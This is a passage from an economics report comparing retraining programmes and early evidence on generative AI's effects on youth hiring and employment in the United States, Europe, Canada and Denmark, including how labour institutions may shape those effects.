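| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults | 14% | 11% after five to six years |
| Year Up | Aged 18 to 24 | 39% | 34% in year 5 |

The fourth evaluation covered Project Quest in San Antonio, which supports people through one to three years of college training for health care jobs. Its participants were still earning more after eleven years. By then, the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance had disappeared.

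The sectoral programmes raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs, not by getting more of them into work. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of participants working in the industries it trained for. Two of its four providers at first placed many participants in jobs early, but later gave participants more training before placing them. The results after this change suggest that the training mattered, not only the help with finding a job.

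Employers and unions in Milwaukee jointly ran the Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, which offered courses of two to eight weeks designed around employers' requests. It raised earnings by at least 27% in the second year. The other two programmes in the same evaluation did about as well without unions helping to run them, so joint control does not seem necessary.

These programmes may work less well for the average displaced factory worker. Before the lottery, WorkAdvance providers tested applicants' reading and maths, required a drug test, and expected them to attend interviews and other sessions. The lottery makes the comparison fair among those who passed, but it can't show how well training would work for those who failed or never applied. Year Up, which had the largest gains, took nobody over 24, while the German evidence suggests that workers over 55 are most at risk.

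The programmes are also small, with a few hundred people in the study at each site. If ten trained applicants fill vacancies that ten other people would have filled, a trial will record a large gain even though no more people are in work. This displacement matters less where employers cannot find enough skilled staff. Katz and colleagues think firms provide too little training in skills that a certificate makes visible to rivals, because rivals can then hire the trained workers away. A public programme can pay for such training regardless of which firm benefits.

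### Retraining for jobs that computers could take next

Some retraining prepared people for jobs that were also at risk of automation. Between 2001 and 2007, the occupations that workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance most often trained for included computer operators, office clerks and transcribing-machine operators, all of which involve a lot of routine work. Common choices also included medical assistants and nursing aides, whose work was harder for computers to take over.

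Hyman thinks the gains in earnings faded because the new skills went out of date. The gains faded only in states where courses were short, which fits his explanation, since short courses tend to teach narrower skills. But the gains would also have faded if workers outside the programme had caught up by gradually learning new skills on the job. His earnings records do not include occupations, so he could not check whether the retrained clerks had lost their jobs again.

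Training providers can help later participants by changing their courses. Around 2004, Per Scholas, a provider in New York, taught people to repair and refurbish computers, and raised their earnings by 35% in the second year. By about 2012, it had switched to broader IT training and gave graduates more help after they started work, and it still raised earnings by 26%. A repair technician from the first group would have needed another course to benefit from the change.

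## Does generative AI affect jobs differently where labour institutions differ?

So far, generative AI's effects on jobs look much the same in countries with very different unions and dismissal rules. Since late 2022, employers in the United States, France and Sweden have hired fewer young people for jobs that generative AI can do, while existing workers have mostly kept their jobs. The main evidence that institutions matter is that experienced staff in these jobs seem to have done better in Europe than in large American firms, but this evidence is weak. AI may also not be the main reason hiring fell.

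### Young workers in the United States

Economists usually rate occupations by how much of their work AI could speed up. In the best-known score, which Tyna Eloundou and co-authors published in 2024, a task counts as 1 if a chatbot could halve the time it takes at the same quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks. If a chatbot alone could halve the time for four of a clerk's ten tasks, and could do so for two more with extra software, the clerk's exposure is 0.5. The score measures what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it.

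Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, combined this score with American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. After November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%.

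Firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to generative AI, but the young people already in those jobs did not leave more often. Base pay hardly changed. Under the Krugman hypothesis, a country with flexible wages would have seen the reverse, with pay adjusting more than hiring.

The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in youth employment comes from records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks outright, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly used it to help with their own work.

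Young workers' employment may have weakened for reasons other than AI. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research that found working from home weakens firms' incentive to hire the young, perhaps because beginners are harder to teach at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, with different controls.

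| Control | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Education explains about half, and with controls for all three, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The economists found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which supports the second explanation.

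The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19% as a description of what happened, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of how many jobs AI has taken.

### Hiring in Europe and Canada

| | Employees under collective agreements | Getting an exposed job | Keeping one |
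|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | Fewer young people hired | Young workers leave no more often |
| Canada | A minority | Harder than before for the unemployed | As likely as in other jobs |
| France | 98% | Fewer young people hired permanently | Young workers' contracts end less often |
| Sweden | Most | Slower hiring of the youngest | Employment of older workers rising |
| Denmark | Most | No measurable effect on hours or earnings | No measurable effect on hours or earnings |

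In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, tracked the permanent contracts of people aged 21 to 29. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main figures, which compare March 2026 with November 2022:

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts that ended | −23% | −6% |

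In the exposed occupations, such as translation, journalism and market analysis, employers hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts than before. Yet firms that use AI intensively employ no fewer people in total than other firms.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose French firms hire 200 young people a year into permanent jobs in one occupation, and 190 such contracts end. Hires then fall by 28% to 144, and endings fall by 23% to 146. Firms hire 56 fewer people a year, but the number employed only goes from growing by 10 a year to shrinking by 2. Of the 56 missing hires, 44 are matched by workers who stayed, leaving firms with fewer vacancies to fill. The fall in hiring could also have caused the fall in endings, because people are less likely to quit when other firms are hiring less.

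Swedish results are similar. A working paper by Magnus Lodefalk and co-authors, summarised by ProMarket, finds little evidence that AI has reduced the total number of jobs, but finds that it has slowed hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where many young women work. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job* (2026) reports that employment of older workers in these fields is rising. It attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. In Ireland, too, a government report quoted by Gizmodo concludes that firms have adjusted mainly through hiring.

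The Canadian evidence conflicts. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

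The Bank of Canada, by contrast, found that unemployed people in occupations exposed to AI have had growing trouble finding work. The Logic, a business news site, reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015–2019. Workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs. The earlier period ended before the pandemic, so some of the change may have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

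Teenage unemployment in Canada is a further reason for doubt. CSLS (2026), a report from a Canadian research institute, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. But the weakness is concentrated among 15- to 19-year-olds, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as analysts or programmers, so something besides AI must be holding back hiring.

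### Why Denmark shows no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys on chatbot use to official Danish records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But earnings and hours did not change for workers or workplaces that adopted chatbots, compared with those that did not. Two years on, the economists could rule out effects larger than 2%, including in early-career jobs.

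This may reflect a real difference between Denmark and the United States, but the two studies also make different comparisons. Suppose all accounting firms, including those that have not bought any AI, stop hiring juniors while they wait to see what it can do. The American method, which compares accountants with nurses, would show a loss of jobs. The Danish method would show no effect, because it compares accounting firms that use chatbots with those that don't, and both groups would have stopped hiring. If instead a slump hit all office work, the American method could count the lost jobs as an effect of AI, while the Danish method would not.

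The Danish study also comes close to testing the role of wage-setting rules. Its null results hold in occupations where pay is flexible, so rigid wages probably do not explain why earnings stayed steady elsewhere in Denmark. However, the study found no effect on hours that such rules could have strengthened or weakened, so it provides little evidence of what they would do if AI started to reduce the demand for labour.

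### Large firms on both sides of the Atlantic

In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by applying one method to both the United States and the European Union. They used online CVs to count positions at large firms from January 2021 to October 2025, and compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month, so a firm shrinking across all its occupations would not affect the result. The table shows how employment had changed by October 2025, relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations.

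| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level staff, most exposed fifth | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Entry-level staff, second most exposed fifth | −2.8% | −2.8% |
| Junior staff, most exposed fifth | −4.0% | −5.3% |
| Junior staff, second most exposed fifth | −5.0% | −5.1% |

The losses are nearly identical and much smaller than the American 19%, partly because comparing workers within firms controls for more of the other possible causes, and partly because job level is a poor proxy for age.

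Europe and the United States differed more when the researchers compared individual occupations at 800 randomly chosen firms. In Europe, the more exposed an occupation was, the more its entry-level employment shrank as a share of the firm (a correlation of about −0.22), while exposed occupations grew at the most senior level. In the United States, the entry-level correlation was only −0.09, and there was no clear pattern among senior staff. At the 300 largest American firms, senior employment in exposed occupations shrank.

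This is consistent with European institutions protecting incumbents and leaving entrants to bear the adjustment. Haapanala and colleagues found a similar pattern for robots in countries with strong unions. But Bagnoli and colleagues did not measure unions, bargaining or dismissal laws. Large firms in Europe and the United States also differ in industry and in how far they have adopted AI, and either difference could explain why senior jobs held up better.

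Another weakness is the measure of exposure, which is based on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks. The researchers preferred it to the usual score because it matched job losses at 30 large companies more closely, and that choice makes the measure more likely to show that exposed jobs shrank. News coverage may also become more negative about an occupation because its jobs are already disappearing. These problems affect the estimated size of the losses more than the comparison between Europe and America, because the measure is the same for both.

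Bagnoli and colleagues also cite two national studies with different results. In the United Kingdom, firms reduced junior employment mainly by hiring less. In Finland, wages and employment in exposed occupations hardly differed from those in other occupations during the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Have institutions protected incumbents again?

The French and Swedish results for generative AI resemble Germany's experience with robots, but labour institutions are not needed to explain them. In Germany, works councils and unions helped existing workers keep their jobs when robots arrived, and firms shrank by hiring fewer people. With generative AI, American firms also stopped hiring without dismissing more people, although few of their employees have a union or legal protection against dismissal.

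A simpler explanation is that firms have not yet needed to dismiss anyone. Employment of young Americans in the most exposed occupations fell by 11% in three and a half years, or about 3% a year. Far more than 3% of young workers leave their jobs in a normal year, so firms could shrink by not replacing everyone who left. Dismissal laws would therefore start to matter only if AI took over work faster than people left.

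AI may also affect beginners first for technical reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish knowledge that people can write down and teach, which AI learns easily, from knowledge that comes with practice. A new lawyer, for example, knows the case law but has never handled a difficult client. If AI replaces the first kind of knowledge and makes the second more valuable, firms everywhere will want fewer beginners and more experienced staff, whatever the local labour laws.

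The similarity might also arise because Bagnoli and colleagues studied large companies, and those with enough staff on both continents appear in both samples. If a consulting firm's head office decides to halve its graduate intake worldwide, graduate hiring will fall in both Paris and Chicago.

Differences in adoption could also hide an effect of institutions. Suppose strict dismissal rules halve the number of a country's firms that adopt AI, but each adopter cuts twice as many entry-level jobs because it cannot cut others. Total job losses would be the same as without the rules, even though the rules had changed both adoption and its consequences. A Banque de France (2026) analysis of a euro-area survey suggests that gaps in AI adoption between countries are widening. According to the ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market*, the effects should appear first in the United States, because it has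 many early adopters and a flexible labour market. Europe may just be at an earlier stage.

Comparing countries cannot show whether labour institutions change AI's effect on jobs, for the same reason it could not show why robots reduced employment in the United States and not in Germany. A direct test would compare similar workers in the same occupation and country, some with a works council or collective agreement and some without, before and after their employers adopted AI. The method Findeisen and colleagues used to study robots in Germany would suit this test well. The Italian rules that change at 15 employees could also help, though mostly for studying small firms.

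### How this wave differs from earlier ones

Robots took over manual work, and earlier computers took over routine clerical work. Generative AI affects translators, analysts, programmers and others who rarely have the strongest union protection. Hau described this mismatch in Denmark, and it exists in the United States too. Some unions have won AI clauses, but these cover only part of the exposed workforce. Dismissal laws and works councils reach more of these workers because they cover offices as well as factories.

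German factories had earlier adjusted to robots through hiring too, but among American telephone operators the losses fell mainly on women already in the job. A dial exchange replaced nearly the whole job overnight, whereas AI has so far taken over some of the tasks in many jobs. If AI becomes able to do a whole job, experienced workers could lose their jobs as the operators did.

People also learn in entry-level jobs. Suppose a trainee costs a firm €35,000 a year for two years and does simple work worth €28,000 a year. The firm loses €14,000 over the two years, but it more than recovers this if the trainee stays another five years and earns it €4,000 a year more than their pay, or €20,000 in all. If AI can do the simple work for €8,000 a year, the trainee's work is worth no more than that, and the firm's loss rises to €54,000. It will then hire a trainee only if the cost falls to €18,000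 a year or less.

Low apprentice pay, or a training levy like the one Dutch industries use, could keep training places open, while a high minimum wage for beginners would close more of them. Without such help, each firm has a reason to leave training to others, and in ten years they may all be short of experienced staff.

Another difference is how fast the cost falls. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, neither wage restraint nor a wage rise would much change when employers automate. Suppose one worker costs €20 an hour and another, with a union agreement, costs €25. If the cost of robots falls by 5% a year, it becomes worth buying one to replace the second worker more than four years before the first. If the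 cost of AI falls 13-fold a year, the difference is about a month.

That calculation exaggerates, because running the model is only part of the cost of using AI. A firm also has to connect the model to its records, reorganise the work and pay somebody to check the results, and those costs fall much more slowly. As long as they make up most of the total, wages will still influence which jobs firms automate. But if cheap AI does the work well, it is less likely than early customer service software to be a so-so technology, because it could produce large savings as well as displace many workers.

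### The case that history misleads

In every earlier wave, people moved into work that machines could not do. Spinners became weavers, and young women who might have been telephone operators became typists. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks for people make these moves possible. They estimate that such tasks were already adding less to American labour demand before generative AI.

An AI that could do nearly all tasks would also do most new ones as soon as they appeared. In the model, labour's share of income would then approach zero. If that share fell from 60% to 6%, output would have to grow tenfold to keep total pay the same. At 10% growth a year, that would take 24 years.

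Economists sometimes reply that people would still have a comparative advantage. If there were not enough computing power for everything, it would go to the most valuable work, and people would do the rest. That is probably right, but the work might not pay enough to live on. No employer would pay a person more than AI would cost for the same task, unless customers preferred a human or the law reserved the work for one. If AI could do an hour's work for €20 today and its cost fell 13-fold a year, two years from now a person could earn at most about 12 cents an hour for that work.

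Most of the institutions described earlier would then stop working as they did. A minimum wage would price people out of the remaining tasks. Retraining would prepare workers for jobs that AI could also do, as happened to some of the Americans who trained as computer operators. A strike would do little damage if production could continue without the strikers. Rules against dismissal could protect existing workers for a time, as the lifetime guarantee protected New York's printers, but employers would not replace those who left. Income support could still work, though governments would have to fund it by taxing profits, because there would be much less pay to tax.

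*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. These dates are much earlier than the group's previous ones, so its forecasts have been far from stable, but the new dates would leave institutions less time to adapt.

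### The case that organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks.

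The Danish results fit this view well. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and workers reported real benefits, yet hours and earnings stayed the same. French firms may be in a similar position. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. The firms expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. If organisational change sets the pace, works councils and unions should matter a great deal, because they can influence how firms reorganise.

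Past delays are a less reliable guide to the pace of change if AI can also reorganise the work. Established firms took decades to reorganise around earlier machines, partly because people had to plan and carry out the change. A new firm that starts with AI has no existing work to reorganise and can take customers from an older rival that is still negotiating with its works council. The older firm's employees may then lose their jobs even though their work was never automated.

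If AI remains better at easily checked tasks than at open-ended ones, beginners could keep falling behind while experienced people still have plenty to do. Beginners often start with work that a senior colleague can check quickly, such as a first draft or a simple piece of code.

The employment data do not yet show which of these views is right. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect on employment. The American figures end in June 2026 and the French ones in March, so they mostly reflect what firms did with weaker models than those now on sale, and they are no test of forecasts about AI that does not exist yet.

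The two views predict different things for experienced workers. If Kapoor and co-authors are right, firms should go on adjusting slowly, mostly through hiring and reorganisation. If the AI Futures Project is right, and firms can put such AI to use quickly, they will soon want to shed experienced staff faster than those staff retire or quit. Dismissals in exposed occupations should then rise first where the law makes them easiest. A study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which may be an early sign of this. A similar rise in France or Germany would mean that AI was displacing workers too quickly for strict dismissal laws to hold back the layoffs.
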